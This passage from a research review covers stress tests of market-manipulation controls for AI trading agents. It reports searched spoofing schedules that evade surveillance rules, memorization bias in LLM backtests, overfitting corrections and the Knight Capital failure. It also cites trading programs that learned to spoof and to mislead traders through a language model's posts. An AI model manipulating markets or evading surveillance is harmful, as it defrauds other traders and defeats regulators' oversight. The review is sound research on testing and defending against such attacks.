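The table shows how many sessions each detector flagged. The written rules caught 64% of schedules drawn at random from the same family but none of those the search selected. A test with only random attacks would have made these rules look moderately good.

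The attacker could avoid alerts and still keep most of its gain. With the linear response and no gate, the scripted strategy gained 12.1 tick-lots per session and raised an alert every time, while the searched schedule gained 9.8 and raised none. However, not all of the 2,400 sessions were successful attacks, and a harmless schedule can easily avoid alerts. In six of the 24 searches, the winning schedule gained nothing, mostly because the assumed response left nothing to gain.

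The trained detector is a logistic regression that combines seven statistics about a session into a probability that the session is manipulative. Its perfect score is less impressive because Nandi and colleagues trained it on 600 random schedules from the same family that the search used. The detector relied most on a feature that all the searched schedules shared and the legitimate scripts lacked, and schedules outside this family might lack it too. A new search that had to avoid all three detectors found no schedule without alerts. This result supports training detectors on examples, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform on other kinds of manipulation. *ReguSim* also supports training on examples, since its trained detector beat the best language models at surveillance.

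The detector's false alerts all fell on the large market maker, which replaces its quotes often. The false alert rate is 15% for this trader and 3% averaged over the five legitimate traders. If one session in 100 were manipulative and the other 99 belonged to market makers like this one, the detector would raise about 15 false alerts for each correct one.

The written rules can also raise false alerts on legitimate traders outside this test. Another legitimate market maker triggered alerts in 39 of 40 sessions, but in none after Nandi and colleagues slightly changed how often it renewed its quotes. The zero false alerts in the table therefore depend on which legitimate traders the researchers included.

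### How much of the gain a cap removes

None of the searched schedules raised an alert under the written rules on the simulator's own price paths, so the remaining gain is the only measure of the cap's effect. The table compares no gate with a cap at twice the normal depth. "Best of all searches" includes a search with three times the budget and a learning program that tried 800 schedules. Gains are in tick-lots per session.

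| Price response | First search | Reduction | Best of all searches | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.78 → 6.14 | 37% | 9.98 → 6.24 | 37% |
| Fitted to Microsoft | 2.84 → 2.68 | 6% | 5.03 → 2.84 | 44% |
| Fitted to Intel | 2.00 → 2.00 | 0% | 3.32 → 2.04 | 39% |

After the first search, the cap seemed nearly useless with the two fitted responses. The stronger searches found much better schedules for the account without a gate but little improvement for the capped one, so the cap now seems to remove about 40% of the gain. A tighter cap, set at the normal depth, removed 59% to 67%. These percentages are rough because Nandi and colleagues picked the best results after seeing the test scores, and the searches did not all use the same test paths.

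Repeating a search from a different random start also changed the attacker's gain by a factor of up to 1.6, as much as some of the differences between controls. In the first search with the Intel response, the attacker gained 2.68 with the per-order gate and 2.00 without it. The search without the gate had missed a better schedule, since the attacker could have sent the same orders that the gate had let through.

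Any finite search has this limitation. Let $G^*$ be the gain of the best possible strategy against a control and $\hat{G}$ the true average gain of the best strategy that a search found. Since the search cannot try everything,

$$\hat{G} \le G^*.$$

A search can prove that a control fails by finding one strategy that beats it. If it finds nothing, the control may be strong or the search may be weak. The estimated reduction, $1 - \hat{G}_{\text{cap}} / \hat{G}_{\text{no gate}}$, compares two lower bounds, so it can err in either direction. It understates the cap's effect when the search without the gate is weak, as happened here, and overstates it when the search with the cap is weak. The bounds apply only inside the simulator. If real prices respond less to displayed orders than simulated prices do, a real attacker may gain less than the search found.

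*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), a research plan from another field, lists four checks that help show whether a search failed to beat a rule because the rule is robust or because the search was poor. The search should rediscover attacks already known to work. Every rule should face the same search budget. Researchers should try every combination of the most important settings near the best strategy found, and test strategies found against one rule on all the others. TradeGauntlet gave the controls equal budgets within each search. The fourth check, testing each schedule against every control, might have exposed the Intel anomaly without a larger search.

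### Dependence on the price response

All these gains come from prices moving in response to displayed orders, so an error in estimating that response changes the estimated benefit of a cap. Nandi and colleagues fitted the response to data for five Nasdaq stocks on one day, 21 June 2012. For each second, they calculated the imbalance at the best three prices on each side and measured how well it predicted the price change over the next second.

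The result depends on the unit of measurement. The estimated effect measured in half-spreads (half the gap between the best bid and ask) was 0.48 for Microsoft and only 0.02 for Apple. Measured in ticks, it was 0.24 and 0.13. The two units give different results because Apple's spread was several ticks wide, while Microsoft's was usually one. When Nandi and colleagues used half-spreads, no searched schedule gained more than 0.12 tick-lots per session with Apple's response. When they used ticks, one schedule gained 0.88. It is unclear from the data which conversion is right for the simulator.

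The fit also describes prediction, not cause, and orders that nobody intends to fill might move the price less.

A single day is little evidence for how much orders move the price, because that effect changes so much. Takahashi (2025), in *Returns and Order Flow Imbalances*, analysed 1,490 trading days of S&P 500 futures and estimated the effect separately for each quarter of an hour. The effect varied within the day and rose sharply when economic news came out. With newer data on the same futures, Hafsi, Lillo and Szymanski (2026), in *Calibration of Passive Market Impact with a Queue-Sensitive Propagator Model*, found that a trade moves the price more when fewer orders are waiting. TradeGauntlet's background depth is constant, so it cannot show whether a cap that works when many orders are waiting would also work when there are few.

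In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) found that an order's distance from the best price is critical to its effect in data from the crypto exchange Coinbase. TradeGauntlet's default response ignores this distance. When Nandi and colleagues counted only orders near the best price, the cap at twice the normal depth removed 16% of the gain with the linear response, 24% with Intel's and none with Microsoft's.

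Nandi and colleagues checked the response to larger orders in ABIDES, where prices come from the reactions of artificial traders. Displays of one, two and six times the normal depth all moved the price by about 0.1 half-spreads within a second. The Microsoft fit predicted 0.07 for the smallest display, which was close, but 0.24 for the largest, which was much too high. If real markets resemble ABIDES here, TradeGauntlet overstates the gain from large displays and therefore the benefit of a cap. The researchers also tried to measure the attacker's profit directly in ABIDES, but the results were too noisy to detect even an effect ten times as large as the fitted responses predict.

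### Schedules tuned on calm prices

The simulator's prices are much calmer than real ones. Over a minute, real returns in the five stocks were two to four times as variable, with more extreme moves. Nandi and colleagues therefore replaced the simulated value with recorded Microsoft and Intel prices, cut into 30 windows of about 12 minutes, and kept the assumed response. They first replayed the schedules found on simulated prices and then repeated the search on the recorded ones. In the repeated search, they always tested a schedule on windows that it had not used. The results without a gate were:

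| Response and prices | Windows with alerts, old schedules | Windows with alerts, new search | Gain, old schedules | Gain, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft fit, Microsoft | 17 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 2.67 | 2.64 |
| Intel fit, Intel | 23 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 2.46 | −5.98 |
| Linear, Microsoft | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 9.73 | 2.70 |

The old schedules kept their gains on real prices but triggered alerts in more than half of the windows. After the new search, the written rules caught the attacker in only three or four windows of 30, so a researcher who tested only the old schedules would have overestimated how well the rules work in realistic conditions.

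With the linear response, staying undetected now reduced the attacker's gain by about 70%. With the Microsoft fit, the average gain hardly changed. The Intel result is too uncertain to show a gain or a loss, with an interval from −22 to 2.4. All the windows come from the same day in 2012, so they cover only a small part of what an attacker might face.

An earlier experiment also found that a manipulator has less effect on prices when it evades detection. In *Market Manipulation*, a 2020 study, Wang and Wellman trained a manipulator and a detector in turn in a simulated market. In every round the manipulator learned to evade the existing detector, and a retrained detector then caught it. Over three rounds, the manipulator's effect on prices fell to 50%, 30% and 22% of its original size. By the end, the manipulator earned slightly less than a trader who made the same kind of trades without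 manipulation. A detector may therefore limit the harm even if an attacker can evade it, though Wang and Wellman caution that a cleverer attacker might keep more of the effect.

### What legitimate traders pay

Nandi and colleagues ran scripted legitimate traders through the same controls, using the Microsoft response. A cap at twice the normal depth had almost no effect on a small market maker or on two programs that bought gradually. The patient market maker lost 31% of its volume but no detectable profit, because it also held smaller and less risky positions. This would have looked like the cap's worst side effect if they had measured only lost volume.

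The tighter cap removed more of the attacker's gain but was much more harmful. The two buying programs completed 20 and 8 percentage points less of their orders, and the two larger market makers could hardly trade.

The throttle on cancellations hurt the large market maker more than the looser cap did. In a 12-minute session, the two together reduced its volume by 9%, while the cap alone had no effect on volume. In separate one-hour tests with the step response, its volume fell from 301 lots to 74 because the throttle repeatedly locked it out. This pattern cannot appear in a test shorter than the throttle's half-hour window.

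Exchanges have tried a related control by charging traders who send many orders for each trade. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2014) linked such a fee in Italy to a collapse in the quantity on offer in the most traded stocks. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard) found little change in market quality in Oslo, and gave the fee's different design as the likely reason. *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* (Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas) found that the market in India improved when the fee applied to all orders, while a selective fee had little effect. TradeGauntlet applies its controls to only one account, and its background traders always offer the same quantity, so it cannot show what happens when many market makers withdraw together.

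### A model that refused to attack

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to do the search program's job. The prompt described the simulator, the gates and the exact surveillance rules, and stated the goal of making gains without triggering alerts. Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, replying that the task was to design spoofing that evades surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers did not try other wordings of the prompt.

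The refusal shows only how one model responded to one openly worded request. It isn't evidence that the controls are strong, because Sonnet never tested them, and a simple random search with 80 attempts had already got past the written rules. A less explicit request or a different model might have produced a different response.

Trading programs can also learn to manipulate markets without being told to. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a simple trading program in a simulated market with profit as its only goal, and it learned to spoof. When Byrd added a spoofing detector to the training, the program learned to avoid spoofing and remained profitable, though less so. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes that firms run such detectors alongside individual models, and use them to check models before deployment or to monitor their live trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*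 describes another experiment, in which a trading program controlled what a language model posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead a trader who followed the mood of the posts, and raised its profit by about 50%. A language model can therefore become part of a manipulation even when another program makes the trading decisions.

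## A review of 18 studies: remembered history and settings chosen after the fact

A replay is not a fair test if the agent's model has memorized how the market moved, or if the researchers chose the settings after seeing the results. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues checked 18 published studies of trading with language models for these two problems and four others. None fully documented how it had dealt with either of the two. Both problems also affect tests of safety layers, because a model that has memorized a crash can make a gate look unnecessary, and a long search through gate settings can make a useless gate look effective.

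### What the 18 studies documented

A study received the top grade for a problem only if it documented every required element in all relevant experiments. For model memory, it had to identify the exact version of each model and show that the model's training data ended before the test period, or use an equivalent control. Some problems did not apply to every study, because two of the 18 only proposed a framework and two simulated artificial markets.

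| Problem | Studies it applied to | Fully documented | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information timing | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of settings and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results for different market periods | 14 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The last row follows the review's text, which gives four studies the top grade. The review's results table and figure give it to six, adding FinCon and TiMi. Four is probably right, because the criterion requires separate results for at least two defined periods. According to the text, FinCon defined only one such period, and TiMi's four cases differed by trading pair.

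Xu and colleagues picked the 18 studies by hand to compare different designs, and they refined their criteria as they went, so the counts do not estimate how common these gaps are in the whole field. The counts also measure how completely studies reported their methods, which does not establish whether their results are biased. In the larger survey by Xia and colleagues, 50 of 80 studies reported a split that kept training data earlier than test data, and 48 reported some control for assets that had dropped out of the market. Xu and colleagues' count of zero is lower at least partly because they required complete documentation.

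An undocumented detail such as the timing of information can change a test's result from a profit to a loss. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and sold it short after bad news. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because it traded at the 4 p.m. close on news published later that evening. It lost 0.07% per trade when each headline became visible only at its minute of publication.

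A program can check for such leaks by replacing all prices and news after a chosen day with random ones. If there is no leak, what the agent received up to that day will not change. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught all of them when it used days on which the agent traded. When it used days at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

### What a model remembers about past markets

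Correct dates on the inputs do not remove what a model learned in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares tripled after a loan to the company was announced in July 2020. The training data probably include both the announcement and the next day's reports of the jump. A model that reads the announcement in a replay can therefore "predict" the jump from memory.

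*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) describes the problem formally. Let $\theta$ be the actual model's parameters, and $\theta_t$ the parameters it would have had if its training data had ended at time $t$. For an input $Q_t$ that contains nothing later than $t$, a replay should measure the decision $\delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t)$, but it measures $\delta_{\theta}(Q_t)$. Inspecting the input cannot reveal the difference, because the input is the same in both cases.

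They then tested GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. Asked only for the closing level of the S&P 500 on a given day, the model was wrong by an average of 0.61% for days before the cutoff and 16.87% for days after it. It was even more accurate for the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, with an average error of 0.34% for month-end values from October 2014 to September 2023. The model had thus learned these values almost exactly, including those from the crash of 2020.

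Hiding the date does not help if the model is still given the news. Given about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4o named the right month for 90% of the days before its training cutoff and the exact date for 47%.

Instructions to ignore later events did not help either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told the model to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters up to its real training cutoff. After that cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, but on only a handful of quarters.

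### How much memory changes the results

A model may remember a price without trading on it, and experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how much memory affects results. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five published trading agents with GPT-4o in two periods when the market rose by about the same amount, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, which came after the model's cutoff. Memory is a plausible reason, but the periods also differed in other ways, and Xu and colleagues caution that a decline after the cutoff does not by itself show that memory is the cause.

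In a more controlled experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues gave two small models extra training on data for 30 stocks from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. One model's accuracy rose from 52% to 72%, and the other's from 55% to 77%. On data the models had not been trained on, accuracy fell by about a fifth. This shows that training on the test period can greatly improve a model's score without improving its ability to forecast.

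*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text up to a cutoff date with versions that had also seen later text. With the later text, the average return of a portfolio based on the DatedGPT model's reading of the news rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points, and its Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. This improvement of about a sixth is much smaller than the differences in *Profit Mirage*. Two other models also improved, but a fourth did not.

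Agents can also do badly in years that their models' training data probably covers. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. With randomly selected stocks, holding the shares had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Both agents did worse than holding in years when the market fell by at least 20%. They should have done better if they had remembered the falls and acted on them.

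Wang also found a gap between what a model remembered and what it used. Without receiving any data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. But showing the model real company names did not improve its forecasts. In replays of 2020 with hidden names and dates, Wang's agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at its low. They sold during the crash, not before it, so these runs showed no sign that the agents knew it was coming.

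There is strong evidence that models remember past markets, but the effect of this memory on their trading results ranges from almost nothing to a large share of the profit. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect for their own model and test period.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to test on data from after the model's training cutoff, but this leaves little history and possibly no crash. All six models in Wang's study have cutoffs after 2022, so their training data may cover both the crash of 2020 and the falling market of 2022. GPT-5.6 Luna's cutoff is February 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5's is June 2026, so their training data may even include the crypto crash of October 2025. The cutoff dates also come from the vendors themselves.

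A short period after the cutoff is not much use as a check on a longer one before it. Some of Lopez-Lira and colleagues' series had only 17 months after the cutoff. If a model is right half the time, its measured accuracy over 17 independent months has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{17}} \approx 12 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A drop in accuracy from 60% to 50% would be invisible in such a sample.

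Another remedy, masking names and dates, works much better for prices than for text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, asked ten models to identify Chinese stocks from masked price data. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from earnings calls, GPT-4o still recognised every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

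In a safety test, a model may be able to use remembered history if it recognises the period, even without knowing which stock it is trading, because a crash affects nearly every stock. In early 2020, an S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, and a model could identify the date from that pattern even in masked data.

Masking can also change how an agent trades. In 38 of 43 pairs of runs, Wang's agents were more exposed to the market when they had real names and dates. Zhu and colleagues gave one model nothing but stock codes and the state of its account. It traded when the codes were real and held only cash when they were masked. A gate may therefore have less to cut when tested on a masked agent than it would with the same agent in live trading. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) tests a trading system built on masked names but does not compare masked and real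 names, so its tests cannot measure this effect.

Researchers can also alter the history so that a remembered outcome is wrong. Li, Zeng and colleagues removed or changed news, replaced price series and altered indicators, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. They attribute this to memory, although the predictions of an agent that nearly always answers "hold" would also rarely change. In a safety test, researchers could move a crash to another month, or let prices recover where they actually collapsed. They would have to change prices, news and related assets consistently, and the result would be an invented market.

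Models trained only on text up to a given date cannot remember later events, if the dates of the texts are reliable. However, each new date requires another model, and DatedGPT trains each one from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (pieces of text). Test results from such a model are also weak evidence of how a gate would work with the larger commercial model that a broker uses.

A fifth approach leaves the model and the data unchanged. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) find a prompt that brings out what a model remembers, then reduce the influence of that memory on its answers. The reduction is stronger for companies and dates that the model seems to know well. For the most affected of five models, the average correction to returns from the remembered period was −67.1%. In a ranking of eleven models, the correlation between results before and after the cutoff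 rose modestly, from 0.78 to 0.85. Xu and colleagues point out that the method uses data from after the cutoff to set the strength of the correction, and that nobody tested a version with fixed settings.

### Why pairing does not remove the effect of memory

In a paired comparison, both accounts use the same model with the same memory, so it might seem that memory cancels out. It usually doesn't, because the gate limits how far each account can act on what the model remembers. Suppose the market is about to fall by 10%, and a gate caps leverage at 1:

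| Agent | Leverage requested | Result without gate | Result with gate | Benefit of gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not remember the crash | 3, long | −30% | −10% | +20 points |
| Remembers it and reduces its position | 0.5, long | −5% | −5% | 0 |
| Remembers it and bets on the fall | 3, short | +30% | +10% | −20 points |

The gate is the same in each row, but it looks useful with the first agent, unnecessary with the second and harmful with the third. A broker whose agent will face unknown future crashes needs the result in the first row.

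Memory, like a simulator error, cancels out only if it affects both accounts equally. For the agent that reduces its position, memory adds 25 points to the account without the gate but only 5 to the account with it, so the measured benefit of the gate is 20 points too low.

A remembered rally causes an error in the same direction. If the model has memorized the price rise and outputs a leverage of 3, the gate reduces the size of a trade that was certain to make money. Memory will therefore tend to make a leverage cap look worse than it would in live trading, with inaccurate memory as the main exception.

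Memory can also affect tests with false news. An agent replaying a month it has read about may recognise an invented report as false, which would make it look more robust than it would be with today's news. Attacks inserted after the agent's decision, as in the SAE test, avoid this problem. Fixed-formula strategies have no memory of past events, but their designers may have chosen the formula knowing the same history.

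Researchers can look for the effect by running four accounts, one for each combination of gate on or off and real or masked names. If masking the names greatly changes the gate's benefit, memory may be affecting the result, but so may the lower exposure of masked agents. The log of requested orders helps distinguish these explanations. An agent that suddenly reduces its requests shortly before a crash, with no warning in the prices or news it received, is probably relying on memory.

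### Twenty useless settings

Even with an agent that remembers nothing, researchers can mislead themselves by trying many settings on the same history and reporting the best. Suppose they test 20 versions of a gate with different caps, thresholds and waiting times. None is better than simply trading less, but each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks good is

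$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Real settings are not independent, because gates with caps of 2.0 and 2.1 will make almost the same trades. When the settings' results tend to agree, the chance is below 64%, and it would be only 5% if all 20 behaved identically. But searches often try many more than 20 settings. SAE's published search command allowed up to 300 replays.

Attack tests have the same problem. Suppose each of the 20 gates lets through 75% of attacks in the long run, and the researchers test each on its own sample of 100. The standard error of each result is 4.3 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 results will be about 67% on average. If the researchers reported only that gate, it would appear to let through about 8 percentage points fewer attacks than it does in the long run.

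What counts as a trial depends on how the researchers choose among their results. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. Five runs of each give 60 results. Researchers who compare the five-run averages choose among 12 candidates, while those who pick the best single run choose among 60. If every candidate were useless and independent, with a 5% chance of looking good, the chance of at least one false success would be 46% with 12 candidates and 95% with 60.

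The review gives the example of FinMem, which has a setting for how willing its agent is to take risks. FinMem chose the setting with the highest return in the test period. It also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for this choice, because both treat the chosen setting as if it had been the only candidate. Xu and colleagues found no study that corrected for the number of settings tried.

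Choosing a favourable period or stock has the same effect. FinMem reported a 62% return on Tesla shares over six months. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test, they got 20% with one model and 5% with another. When such agents were tested over the longer period from 2004 to 2024, most of their advantage over simple strategies disappeared.

### Held-out periods and corrected scores

The simplest protection is a held-out period. Researchers choose the settings on earlier data, freeze them, and test once on later data. If they look at the result, adjust the gate and test again, they have used the later data to choose the settings too. They should keep a list of every configuration they tried, including those they abandoned, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

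Without a held-out period, researchers can require stronger evidence for each setting. If they test 20 settings, a significance threshold of 0.25% for each, instead of 5%, keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5%. This works for any measure with a valid significance test, but researchers can end up rejecting useful settings if many of the 20 are nearly the same.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, compares the best result with what luck would produce. If $N$ independent settings are all useless and their Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of $s$, the best one will on average be about

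$$SR_0 = s\left[0.423\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{eN}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $e \approx 2.718$. For 20 settings this is $1.9s$. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that the chosen setting's true Sharpe ratio exceeds $SR_0$:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3\,SR + \frac{\gamma_4 - 1}{4}SR^2}}\right).$$

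$T$ is the number of returns, $\gamma_3$ their skewness and $\gamma_4$ their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. The Sharpe ratios must be for one period, such as a day.

Suppose the best of 20 settings has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over a year of daily returns, and the 20 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck alone would produce a best ratio of about 0.95. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 60%. A calculation that ignored the other 19 settings would give an 88% probability that the true ratio was above zero.

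The probability of backtest overfitting is a different measure. It estimates how often the setting that wins on one part of the data does worse than the median setting on the rest:

1. Record the returns of all settings for the same periods.
2. Cut the history into an even number of blocks, for example 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks and find the setting that did best in them.
4. Check whether that setting falls below the median in the other half.
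5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.

If all the settings are equally useless, the winner will fall below the median about half the time. A low probability of this suggests that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't mean that the best setting makes money.

These methods were designed for returns, and only some of them also work for safety measures:

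| Method | Drawdown and CVaR | Attack success and false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out period | Yes, but it must contain a crash to test protection in one | Yes, with attacks that the researchers did not use for tuning |
| Stricter threshold | Yes, but a valid test is hard to get from one crash | Yes |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | No, its formula is specific to the Sharpe ratio | No |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | CVaR yes, drawdown only roughly | Yes, if every setting faces the same attacks in each block |

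Drawdown is hard to measure across separate blocks because it depends on the order of returns, and joining the blocks creates a sequence that never happened. A drawdown rule in the gate adds another problem because its decisions in one block depend on losses in earlier blocks.

A single crash can also distort the probability of backtest overfitting. The crash always falls in one half of the data, where a tight cap performs best, while a loose cap may perform best in the calm half. The best setting in either half may then do badly in the other, which looks like overfitting even if the tight cap reliably protects the account. Researchers should therefore compare settings separately for calm periods and crashes.

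### Thousands of bars, one crash

None of these corrections can make up for a lack of crashes. A three-month replay with 15-minute bars has about 8,700 bars, and the 1% CVaR is an average over the worst 87. That sounds like a reasonable sample, but bad bars come in clusters. If $k$ bad bars fall into equal clusters of $c$ bars each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between losses in the same cluster, they are worth roughly

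$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (c-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With three clusters of 29 bars and a correlation of 0.5, the 87 bars are worth about 5.8 independent ones. Switching to one-minute bars gives 1,310 bad bars in the same three clusters, which are worth about 6.0. Fifteen times as much data has added almost nothing about how the gate performs in a crash.

Running the agent again doesn't help either, because every run uses the same market history. Wang's main study had 91 runs in only three market periods, so its uncertainty estimates for average stock-picking skill used the 18 combinations of model and period instead of treating the 91 runs as independent.

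Even twenty years of data can contain very few severe falls. Li, Kim and colleagues classified a year as a bear market if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%. 2008 appears to be the only bear market in their data, since the fall in 2022 was just under 20%. Their finding that the agents lost heavily in bear markets may therefore come from many stocks in a single crisis.

The small number of crashes also limits what researchers can conclude from a perfect record. The calculation is the same as for rare failures in repeated attack tests, except that it counts independent crashes instead of runs. If a gate prevented liquidation in one crash, its true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. After five crashes without a failure, it could be as high as 45%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 independent crashes without a failure, which is more than any crypto market has had.

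A longer history would include more crashes, but a language model's training data is likely to include accounts of them. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing the gate and the model separately. A gate with fixed rules has no memory, so they can run it with simple trading formulas through decades of stock market crashes. They can use market data from the months after the model's training cutoff to learn what orders the model requests and how it reacts when the gate cuts them. Neither test shows what the model would do in a crash that was not in its training data. Researchers can study that with invented crashes, as long as they report how the results change with the assumed speed and depth of the fall.

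## Knight Capital and the difference between tested and deployed controls

A replay tests one copy of a safety layer, on a test machine, with settings the researchers chose. The copy that trades with real money may be different. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unwanted trading, because one of its servers still ran old code and none of its position limits could stop an order. American and European rules therefore require more than a test on past data. Many language-model agents fall short of such rules, and some have safety controls that their orders never pass through.

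### One server out of eight

The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's system and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

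Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function originally counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would send orders indefinitely.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the reused flag started Power Peg on the eighth.

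The router sent millions of child orders in response to 212 customer orders. The child orders resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions worth about $3.5 billion and short positions worth about $3.15 billion.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

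Knight's technicians made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. More customer orders then activated the old code on those servers. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades, but the limit was not automatically connected to order entry. The firm also had no overall capital limit that could block orders. Its main risk monitor displayed positions after the trades. It raised no alerts, did not show the limits, and fell behind when volume was high.

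The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million per second, so enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the orders within the first second.

Some other common controls would have done little. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have let nearly everything through. A cap on net exposure, which subtracts short positions from long ones, would have measured only about $350 million at the end. Knight's limit on how far an order's price could be from the market did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

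The SEC also found that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Such a check could be simple. If parent order $i$ is for $Q_i$ shares, its child orders $j$ must satisfy

$$\sum_j \left(q_{ij}^{\text{filled}} + q_{ij}^{\text{waiting}}\right) \le Q_i.$$

For a customer order of 1,000 shares, the router would have to stop once its completed trades and waiting orders together totaled 1,000 shares. This check does not depend on market conditions or on why the router is sending too many orders. It would have to run outside the faulty Power Peg function, which no longer kept its own count.

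### What a replay would have found

An offline replay of the intended software would have used the new code, which worked, so even a very long replay would probably have passed. The table pairs the main faults with tests that could have found them.

| Fault | Would a replay of the new code find it? | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| One server lacked the new code | No | Compare the installed code on all eight servers |
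| Power Peg no longer counted completed trades | No, unless someone also ran the old code | Rerun old functions after changing shared code |
| The position limit could not block orders | Only if the replay included the real link between them | Push a test account over its limit |
| Nobody acted on the warning emails | No | Send a test warning and time the response |
| Removing the new code spread the fault | No | Practise the removal on a copy of all eight servers |

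The missing link between limits and orders is the easiest of these faults to overlook. In a typical replay, researchers program the simulator to reject any order above the limit. Their results would show the limit working, even though nothing in the real system enforced it. A replay can find this fault only if it sends orders through the same software that the real system uses to check them before they reach the exchange.

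Knight's own review had a similar weakness. Its compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended. The department did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the risk monitor could not block an order.

A test of the installed system could have reached the faulty server with only eight orders carrying the new flag, one for each server. If orders were assigned to servers at random, 23 would give a 95% chance of reaching it, because the chance of missing it would be $(7/8)^{23} \approx 0.05$. Installing the code in stages did not help, probably because no orders with the flag arrived until 1 August.

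Even a replay that included the faulty server would have estimated the size of the loss poorly. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Recorded prices would have left out most of the effect of Knight's orders moving prices against it.

### What SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight's router failed. It applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange or similar trading system (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Their controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

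The broker must keep the financial controls under its direct and exclusive control. A customer can therefore add a gate to a trading agent, but that gate cannot replace the broker's controls. The rule covers securities, so it would not apply to the Bitcoin and Ether futures on Binance in the SAE test.

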